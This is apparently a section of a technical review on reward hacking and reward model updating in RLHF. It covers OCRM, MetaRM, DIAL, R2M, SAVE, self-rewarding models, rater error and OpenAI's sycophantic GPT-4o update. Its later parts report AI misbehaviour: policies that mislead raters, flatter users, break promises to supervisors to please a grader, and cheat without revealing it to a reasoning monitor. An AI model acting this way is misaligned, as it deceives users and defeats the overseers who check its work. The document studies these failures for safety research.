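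In a follow-up study, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues give the strongest evidence that the KL reference matters most. They kept the reward model fixed and trained the policy with GRPO, periodically resetting the reference to the current policy. On the same summarisation task, the resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a small Qwen model. The larger Qwen model did not improve. The result for Pythia 1B is higher than OCRM's 73.6%, but the policy algorithm, tuning and training length also differed.

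In theory, resetting the reference k times and running each stage to completion gives the same best policy as dividing the penalty's weight β by k. But neither a weaker penalty from the start nor one that weakened on a schedule matched the resets, so the result must also depend on the path training takes.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tracked the fixed reward model's loss on new responses from the policy, using labels from the gold model. After each reset, the policy's reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The loss fell as training continued past that point, so the fixed reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Their explanation is that longer training moves the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response causes a large change in score. Such peaks are more likely to be errors in the reward model than real differences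 in quality. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions rather than text.

On chat prompts with Qwen models, the resets made little difference or lowered the win rate, compared with a well-tuned fixed penalty. OCRM's small gains on chat may therefore come from something else, such as the weights, the refitting or chance. Together, the language model experiments support training in stages with a moving reference, but they hardly test the weighted loss because the weights were so close to 1.

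### When to reweight instead of collecting labels

OCRM is a middle option between keeping the reward model fixed and paying for fresh labels, and it adds little compute. On eight A100 GPUs, three stages with Pythia 1B took 653 minutes, versus 549 for ordinary PPO with the same number of policy samples. Each retraining took about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 to fit the reward model.

Developers also need to know how probable each response was under the model that wrote it. They can easily compute this if they kept the SFT model, but usually can't for a public dataset with responses from several companies' models. Ackermann and colleagues name this requirement as the method's main limitation.

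Reweighting makes the most sense when developers have many old labels but cannot buy new ones. With small datasets, OCRM still improved on PPO, but DPO and WPO did better than either. The old data must also include enough responses like those the policy now writes, which developers can check quickly by computing the effective sample size of the raw weights. If it is 31, as in the length example, developers would learn more about the current policy from 100 new labels than from 1,000 reweighted ones.

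### Pooling labels from several rounds

Weighting could also help developers who collect fresh labels and want to keep the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues tested it only with labels on a single SFT model's responses, so extending it to labels pooled from several rounds is an inference from the mathematics. The natural denominator for the weight is then the pair's average probability under the policies that generated the responses, with each policy counted in proportion to its share of the labels.

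If the current policy generated a share s of the pool, this average is at least s times the pair's probability under the current policy, so no weight can exceed 1/s. Apart from sampling variation, the effective sample size is therefore at least the number of fresh labels.

Suppose developers in the length example add 100 labels on pairs from the current policy to the 1,000 old labels. The pool now has 1,000 short pairs and 100 long ones. An unweighted fit gives a slope of 2.05, so the reward model still scores longer responses higher. With weights of 0.22 for short pairs and 8.8 for long ones, the slope is −0.71 again. The effective sample size is about 155, compared with 31 for the old labels alone and 100 for the new ones.

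This example favours reweighting because it has only two kinds of pair, and both policies write both kinds. Real responses are long, and even policies from neighbouring rounds may give the same text very different probabilities. Most old pairs would then get weights close to zero, and the reward model would learn almost entirely from the latest labels. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, reweighting did worse than pooling all the labels without weights.

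## Updating the reward model on the policy's responses without outside labels

Reweighting does not use the policy's new responses, although they are easy to generate. Several methods train the reward model on them without asking a rater or a separate judge which ones are better.

In the length example, unlabelled responses don't show how raters would rank long ones. The old labels compare only 50-word and 100-word responses, so they fit a true reward of 2.5u, under which longer is always better, as well as they fit 4u − u². Raters would prefer 300 words to 250 in 78% of cases under 2.5u, but in only 32% under 4u − u². The old labels and the unlabelled responses are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. If it ranks long responses correctly, that is because of an assumption in the method or knowledge that a language model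 gained in pretraining.

### Combining unlabelled responses with old labels

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) introduces RLP, which first trains a reward model and a PPO policy in the usual way. It then samples 10 responses to each prompt from that policy, retrains the reward model using the old labels and the new responses, and trains a fresh policy from the SFT model.

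They tried two ways of using the responses. The multi-view version adds a loss that makes the reward model's internal representations of two responses to the same prompt more alike, keeping what the responses share and discarding the rest. This is meant to remove superficial detail, but responses to the same prompt also differ in quality, and only the old labels stop the loss from discarding information about quality too.

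The synthetic-label version groups the 10 responses by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of them, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. This assumes that the most common answer is usually the best, which is reasonable for a factual question. But open-ended prompts rarely produce a dominant answer, so the method tends to skip them.

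With LLaMA-7B, simulated raters gave PPO a 46.8% win rate against an older OpenAI model, compared with 49.1% for the multi-view version and 50.2% for the synthetic-label version. With human labels and human judges, the win rates were 55.1%, 56.5% and 57.4%, respectively. Each win rate is based on 805 prompts, so the sampling error is nearly two percentage points.

The synthetic labels agreed with the simulated raters only 59% of the time. The original reward model's rankings of pairs of the policy's responses agreed 56% of the time, and retraining on those rankings still gave a win rate of 48.9%. More than half of the improvement over PPO therefore didn't depend on the grouping by meaning, and may have come from refitting the reward model and restarting the policy. Reweighting the old labels did better than RLP in Ackermann and colleagues' comparison.

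MetaRM is the remedy that Dou and colleagues propose for the shrinking differences between scores. Each training step has four parts:

1. The reward model scores several of the current policy's responses to each prompt.
2. A temporary change to its parameters moves those scores further apart.
3. Developers compute the Bradley-Terry gradient on a batch of old labels, using the temporary parameters.
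4. They apply that gradient to the original parameters and discard the temporary ones.

The procedure is meant to learn most from the old labels that also help to separate the new responses. In the length example, however, it works against this aim. The temporary change makes the slope steeper, which fits the old labels better than the real slope does, so the real update raises the slope less than ordinary fitting would. Dou and colleagues measured more widely spread scores after training, so a large reward model may behave differently. The ranking in the example does not change, because the slope stays positive and the 300-word response still scores higher.

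Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy for several rounds and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the SFT model's on 100 prompts per task. For helpfulness, the policy won 39% of comparisons after one round, 62% after two, 73% after three and 67% after four. For summaries, its win rate peaked at 78% in the fourth round and fell to 72% in the fifth. Human raters gave similar figures. The best helpfulness policy also beat ordinary PPO by 65% to 5%, but it had gone through three rounds of training. Dou and colleagues did not repeat the rounds with plain refits to the old labels, so it is unclear how much the temporary step contributed.

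Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to make the reward model's internal representations of old and new responses similar. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output called a critic, which learns to tell the labelled old responses from the unlabelled new ones. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, which is the smallest average change that would turn one set into the other. DIAL trains the underlying language model to shrink this distance while the reward output keeps fitting the old labels. If both succeed, a rule that separates good old responses from bad ones may also work on the new ones.

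They tested this during PPO with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, adapting the reward model to fresh responses after every pass over the prompts. The policy had to answer harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and refuse harmful ones. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. This is a favourable test because refusals are easy to recognise in both old and new responses.

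DIAL's other experiments suggest that the method works better when the unlabelled text differs little in substance from the labelled text. With labelled English answers to legal questions and unlabelled Korean translations, the method raised accuracy in Korean from 60% to 68%, almost the 69% reached with Korean labels. With labelled fragments of student essays and unlabelled whole essays, it raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.516 to 0.577, while training on labelled whole essays gave 0.857. Translation barely changes how good an answer is, but a whole essay can succeed or fail in ways that a fragment can't. Policy training also changes the substance of responses, so the essay result is probably the better guide to how well the method would work on the policy's responses.

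Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the reward model can match the wrong responses. In the length example, the two sets look identical whether 250 words is paired with 50 and 300 with 100, or 250 with 100 and 300 with 50. Only the second pairing gives the right ranking when the true reward is 4u − u², and nothing in the unlabelled responses favours it.

### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

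R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as a new input. These are the internal values that the policy computes at each token of a response. Responses with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers, so these states may carry information about response quality.

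R2M adds an attention layer that uses the reward model's internal state at the last token to look up relevant information in the policy's hidden states. R2M then computes the score from a weighted average of that internal state and the lookup result, giving the lookup result more weight as training proceeds.

After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt and trains the reward model on this preference pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term is lower when one response's score clearly stands out from its group. R2M updates only the attention layer and the scoring layer, which limits the computation needed. Because the preference pairs come from scores, R2M also trains the reward model on silver labels, which D2PO deliberately avoids.

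The table compares versions that train the policy with RLOO. The chat figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a Llama-3-8B policy, and the summarization figures are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

| Version | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Hidden states added, reward model not trained further | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Scoring layer trained on silver labels, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
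| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Silver labels alone improved results on chat but worsened them on summaries. Adding the hidden states improved both. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain.

The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. This is the strongest sign that a reward model can improve without new labels. The hidden states come from a separately pretrained model, so they may contain knowledge about good writing that the reward model lacked. But other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so the test does not measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own new responses, where over-optimisation occurs.

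### Language models that grade their own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 graded responses. The model had written the grades itself, but they kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

In each round, the model writes four responses to a new prompt and grades each out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It grades every response three times and averages the results. The responses with the highest and lowest averages form a pair for DPO, unless those averages are equal. The updated model then writes and grades the responses in the next round.

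The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. Its grades also agreed more closely with human rankings. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expect the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes the weakness in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers.

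### SAVE: training a reward model on its own grades

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, apply self-grading to a separate reward model. Their method, SAVE, adds a value head, a small extra output that reads only the prompt and predicts the average score V of the policy's responses to it. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model gives each a score R.
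2. SAVE subtracts V from each score. Responses at or above V form the high group, and those below it form the low group.
3. Responses too close to V are dropped as ambiguous. If either group is then empty, the prompt is skipped.
4. The reward model trains to move the high group's scores above V and the low group's below it.
5. The value head trains to predict the average of all 16 scores.
6. The updated reward model scores the responses again, and the policy trains on the results with GRPO or a similar algorithm.

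The loss in the fourth step has two parts:

high loss = average over the high group of −log(e^R / (e^V + sum of e^R over the high group))

low loss = −log(e^V / (e^V + sum of e^R over the low group))

The high loss is smallest when all the scores in that group are equal, so SAVE doesn't train the reward model to rank good responses against one another.

At first, the filter keeps only responses that score at least 1.1 points above or below V. The threshold then falls steadily and reaches zero halfway through training, after which SAVE uses every response.

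Wang and colleagues illustrate SAVE's advantage with a passage about early colour film. Asked for its topic, the policy gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.47 and 7.72. A simpler method that pairs the highest and lowest scores would teach the reward model to prefer the second wording. SAVE puts both answers in the high group because they scored above V, the value head's prediction of the average score, which was 5.38. But if these were the highest and lowest scores, the true average was about 7.6, so SAVE avoided the mistake only because the value head's prediction was more than two points too low.

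The table shows average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks, starting from a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference labels | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest score paired with lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE with each group's actual average as V | 69.0 | 68.6 |
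| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Full SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The best result, 77.3, is 1.3 points above the original reward model and 0.9 above more training on existing labels. Replacing GRPO with RLOO or another algorithm lowered the score to 76.8 or 76.5, so a good part of the gain depends on the algorithm. On PPE Preference, the original model scored 68.4, and SAVE scored 67.5 with one policy and 68.6 with the other.

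Replacing the predicted average with the real one, with no other change, caused the collapse to about 69, which shows how delicate self-grading is. This is probably because a real average always puts some responses in the low group, even when all 16 are good.

The policies improved too. With Qwen3-4B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% for GRPO with the fixed reward model and 53.3% with SAVE. A fresh policy trained on SAVE's final reward model reached 54.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the same three policies scored 30.2%, 33.5% and 33.9%. The policy scored 31.9% before this training, so training with the fixed reward model had lowered its score. GPT-4.1-mini judged both tests, and Wang and colleagues note that human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

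### When self-grading sharpens judgement and when it entrenches errors

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple form of self-grading, in which a response's reward is its log probability under the current policy. If training fits this reward exactly, with no extra scaling, each round squares the odds between any two responses. If the policy initially prefers one response to another by 60% to 40%, the 60% rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

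Suppose raters prefer the response the policy initially favors on 70% of prompts and the other response on the remaining 30%. After three rounds with no outside information, the policy writes the better response 68% of the time on average, up from 54%. But on the 30% of prompts where the policy initially favored the worse response, its probability of writing the better one falls from 40% to 4%. Later outside labels would have trouble correcting this, because the policy now seldom writes the response raters would choose on those prompts.

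Training a reward model on its own grades involves a similar trade-off. If its errors vary at random, training on many responses can average them out and leave the patterns it usually gets right. A consistent error grows stronger instead, as it would if D2PO's reward model were trained on silver labels. In the length example, a 300-word response scores 0.625 above the average of the two long responses, and a 250-word response scores 0.625 below it. SAVE's filter would drop both at first but admit them after a fifth of the training, and training on them would then push the slope further in the wrong direction.

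SAVE's theory has a related problem. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training supplies useful examples because it leads the policy to responses on which the reward model makes larger errors, but the reward model's own grades are also least trustworthy on those responses. Singhal and colleagues saw a similar problem in their trials with D2PO, where training often failed when the policy judged its own responses.

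### Tasks with checkable answers

Known answers to mathematics problems and automatic tests for programs can show which of two responses is right without a rater. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses tasks with such checks to update its critic. According to Kimi's website, the model itself acts as the critic on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a research report. The critic compares pairs of responses using rubrics, some of which people wrote for particular kinds of instruction. It first learned from preference datasets, so it began with outside labels.

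During reinforcement learning, the policy also answers checkable prompts, and the results of the checks continually update the critic. The critic trains on new responses and new outside information, though this information is about correctness, not preference. Moonshot reports that these updates also improve the critic's judgement on subjective tasks. It doesn't report a comparison with a critic that wasn't updated, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

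Some of what the critic learns from checkable tasks should transfer. A critic that has seen many confident but wrong solutions may get better at detecting unsupported claims in a report. But it can learn little from these tasks about tone or how much detail a reader wants. In the length example, it might learn that longer solutions aren't correct more often, but not that raters prefer 200 words.

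*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses a similar signal for AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps. A language model reads reports of failed and successful runs and proposes new criteria for a rubric. A criterion is useful only if a judge would answer it differently for the two kinds of run, and sharper criteria replace those that apply to nearly every run. Like MetaRM, this method is meant to restore a judge's ability to tell responses apart, but it requires the differences in score to match success and failure, while MetaRM accepts any difference.

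### Outside judgement in methods that do without new labels

Even the methods that train without new outside labels used outside judgement to decide when to stop. In MetaRM's fourth round of dialogue training, the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate fell, and Dou and colleagues used GPT-4 and human raters to find the best round. Yuan and colleagues saved their self-rewarding model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each version with the previous one on 253 prompts.

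Such checks need far fewer labels than training does. With 200 labelled pairs of the policy's latest responses, developers can measure the reward model's accuracy with a sampling error of about three and a half points. In the length example, no number of unlabelled responses can show which of the two possible rewards is the true one. Ten labels comparing 250-word responses with 300-word ones would identify it about 94% of the time.

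## Errors that come from the people and models who give the labels

Ten labels can show which of two rewards is the true one only if the labels reflect the true reward. Most of the experiments so far guarantee this by using one gold reward model both to give the labels and to score the results. Real raters, users and AI judges make mistakes, and a reward model trained on their labels learns those mistakes too.

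### Reward model error and rater error

In the length example, the reward model overrated 300-word responses because raters had compared only short ones. The raters could judge the longer responses correctly, so new labels corrected the error. New labels do not help when the raters themselves prefer the wrong response, because training moves the reward model's predictions towards whatever the raters prefer.

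Suppose nine out of ten of the policy's answers to a factual question are hesitant and correct, and the tenth is confident and wrong. Raters who don't look up the answer prefer the confident one 65% of the time. A reward model that initially predicts a 50% preference for the confident answer will move to 65%, so it predicts the raters more accurately but now scores the wrong answer higher. At β = 0.1, the best policy under these scores multiplies the odds of the confident error by about 490, which raises it from 10% of answers to 98%. If developers then reset the KL reference to this policy, the next round multiplies the odds by the same factor again.

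Random mistakes do less harm than mistakes that raters share, because random ones average out. If raters pick the wrong response by accident in 20% of comparisons, the better one still wins 80% of the time, and more labels make the ranking more certain. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement rates of 63% to 77% among raters, or between raters and researchers, in three well-known projects. These figures can't show which kind of mistake is more common, since raters who all believed the same confidently stated error would agree perfectly.

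### How the policy decides what raters see

Casper and colleagues describe a feedback loop that arises when the reward model is updated on the policy's own responses. The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy's responses become the next round's data. Features the reward model overrates become more common in the data, and features it underrates disappear. Errors can build up this way and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing alternatives.

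In the example above, 18% of the policy's pairs initially contain one correct answer and one confident error. This share falls to 3.6% after the first round of training and to about one pair in 13,000 after a second round with a reset reference. If developers then hired raters who checked every fact, those raters would almost never see a correct answer to choose.

Overrated features are easier to correct in online RLHF than underrated ones. The policy keeps producing an overrated feature, so careful raters can still mark it down as long as some responses lack it. An underrated feature may never appear again, so raters may have no chance to correct the error. Casper and colleagues argue from earlier work and do not measure how often this happens in language models, but they consider the problem tractable. Showing raters responses from several versions of the policy, as Bai and colleagues did,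 is a partial remedy.

### Paid raters, users and AI judges

| Label source | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Often dollars per judgement for careful work | Minutes to weeks | Missed mistakes; shortcuts such as trusting a confident tone |
| Users | Almost nothing per rating | Continuous, but only after release | Favouring agreeable responses; unrepresentative or malicious ratings |
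| AI judges | Cents or less per judgement | Seconds | The judge's own blind spots and stylistic preferences, repeated across labels |

Developers often pay raters per example, which rewards them for rushing. But Casper and colleagues cite a study in which even raters with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They also warn that people doing this kind of work increasingly hand it to chatbots, in which case the developer is paying for human labels but getting AI ones.

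AI judges are cheap enough to label every pair. The 500 GPT-4 labels in the D2PO chat test cost 12 cents each. But a policy trained on an AI judge's labels learns from one model's approximation of human values and can learn to exploit that model's biases, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A policy that grades its own responses has the same problem, with no outside check on its labels.

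Google DeepMind's simulated raters made only random mistakes, so that study says little about how online updating copes with shared ones.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

The most direct evidence with an updated reward model comes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose summarisation policies learned to copy because raters rewarded copying. The researchers did not measure how often the raters were wrong.

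Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured rater error against known answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for the chosen answer. They asked 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge whether responses were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Each task used 250 questions. The raters approved more responses after training, although correctness barely improved.

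| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong responses approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The experiment suggests what might go wrong if developers collected the next batch of labels from the misled evaluators or people like them. It does not show that updating the reward model causes or worsens this problem, because the rewards stayed fixed during training and the misled evaluators supplied none of the training labels.

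Even that conclusion is now in doubt for the question-answering task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

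They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to passages with missing text but kept the newer model and written reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the model or the written reasoning must also matter. They did not repeat the human study or retrain a policy on the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

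*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some labelling work, but it makes the finding much narrower. The question-answering results show the effect of training on judgements that nobody could check, and the successful rerun suggests that giving the judge the source text can remove much of the problem.

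### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes user ratings as one likely cause of the sycophancy in a GPT‑4o update, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others, involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. How much the ratings contributed is therefore unknown. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that the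 company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Tests before release looked good, including a trial in which a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had warned that when human approval is used both to train a model and to test it, people can miss the same mistake both times.

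OpenAI does not say whether it updated a reward model while training this policy. The episode is evidence that user ratings can favour the wrong behaviour in a real product, but it can't show the effect of repeatedly updating a reward model on such ratings. More ratings of the same kind would presumably have reinforced the preference for that behaviour.

### Models that follow their grader

The examples so far involve particular features, such as copying or flattery. A policy might also learn, more generally, to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

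The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One set of documents described an automated grader that rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise during training across 14 coding evaluations that used neutral choices of programming style. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

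The grader in the documents was a fictional program for scoring code, and Højmark and colleagues do not describe a preference reward model that was updated during the run. Their results therefore do not show that online RLHF produces this tendency. Fresh labels would be a poor way to detect it in a policy. Where the raters' preferences match the developers' wishes, a policy that follows either one writes the same responses. Where they differ, the labels reward the policy that follows the raters.

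### Better raters, several sources and audits

Developers can try to reduce raters' errors by giving them more time, the relevant source text, tools for running code, or an AI assistant that points out possible mistakes. Information seems to matter more than effort alone. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, yet made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely tested AI assistance on subtle, misleading errors.

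Combining label sources helps if their mistakes differ. If three sources are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority vote is still wrong 20% of the time. Adding a source can also hurt, as OpenAI found when user ratings diluted a better signal.

Audits can show whether the reward model fails to match the raters or the raters themselves are wrong. A small panel with ample time and access to sources could judge 200 pairs of the policy's latest responses. Ordinary raters would label the same pairs, and developers would never use them for training. More labels from the ordinary raters should help if the reward model disagrees with them, but would reinforce the mistake if they disagree with the panel. The panel has to be better than the ordinary raters, which is difficult in fields where experts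 disagree.

OpenAI's expert testers were an informal audit of this kind. The company has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when user trials look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy.

### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model appears to favour. It can add one new penalty each time, written as a description of the habit. A smaller model checks every response against the active penalties, and the policy trains on

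r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

Dynalize drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling and short stories. For counselling, they used a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps. AI judges scored the results from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

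| Task and stage | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, last 50 steps | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, last 50 steps | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The model that wrote the penalties also judged these tests, which could favour Dynalize. For counselling, two other AI judges scored the same conversations and found end-of-training gaps at least as large as the first judge did. No psychologist rated the final policies, so the gain as judged by the original source of the labels was not measured.

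Some bad habits seem to come from a limit of pairwise labels that better raters would not remove. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". A rater comparing two replies to one prompt could reasonably prefer the one with "Okay". The harm comes from repetition across many conversations, which a single comparison doesn't show.

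Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one. When they trained a new policy against the retrained model, quality rose and fell as before, and the policy mostly developed new habits that exploited the model. This shows that fixing a list of known faults leaves others for the policy to find. The result doesn't rule out repeated updating with outside labels, because they retrained the reward model only once, before the run, and based the new labels on the penalties and the old reward model's scores.

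Dynalize can respond to a habit only after it has appeared, and only if the model writing the penalties identifies it as bad. It would miss a confidently stated error that this model also judges to be correct.

### Could reward hacking become less visible?

Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other until they reach a "newly obfuscated equilibrium" of reward hacking, where the policy still exploits the evaluator in ways that are harder to detect. They recommend anchoring the loop in outside preferences or training the evaluator against the policy's exploits.

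An experiment by Baker and colleagues with coding agents shows that optimising against a detector can hide the behaviour it detects. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning was good at catching cheating, but when training began to penalise what it caught, agents could learn to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. However, the experiment tested a monitor of reasoning, not a reward model learning from fresh preference labels.

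None of the experiments described here observed the full equilibrium in online RLHF. In Baldo and colleagues' retraining test, the policy switched to new exploits, but the same penalty-writing model still found them. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation shrank over four rounds of updating, but they used gold labels, which ruled out rater error. A proper test would run many rounds with ordinary human raters and have a more careful panel judge a sample from each round. The warning would be right if the reward model kept matching the raters' judgements while those judgements moved further from the panel's.
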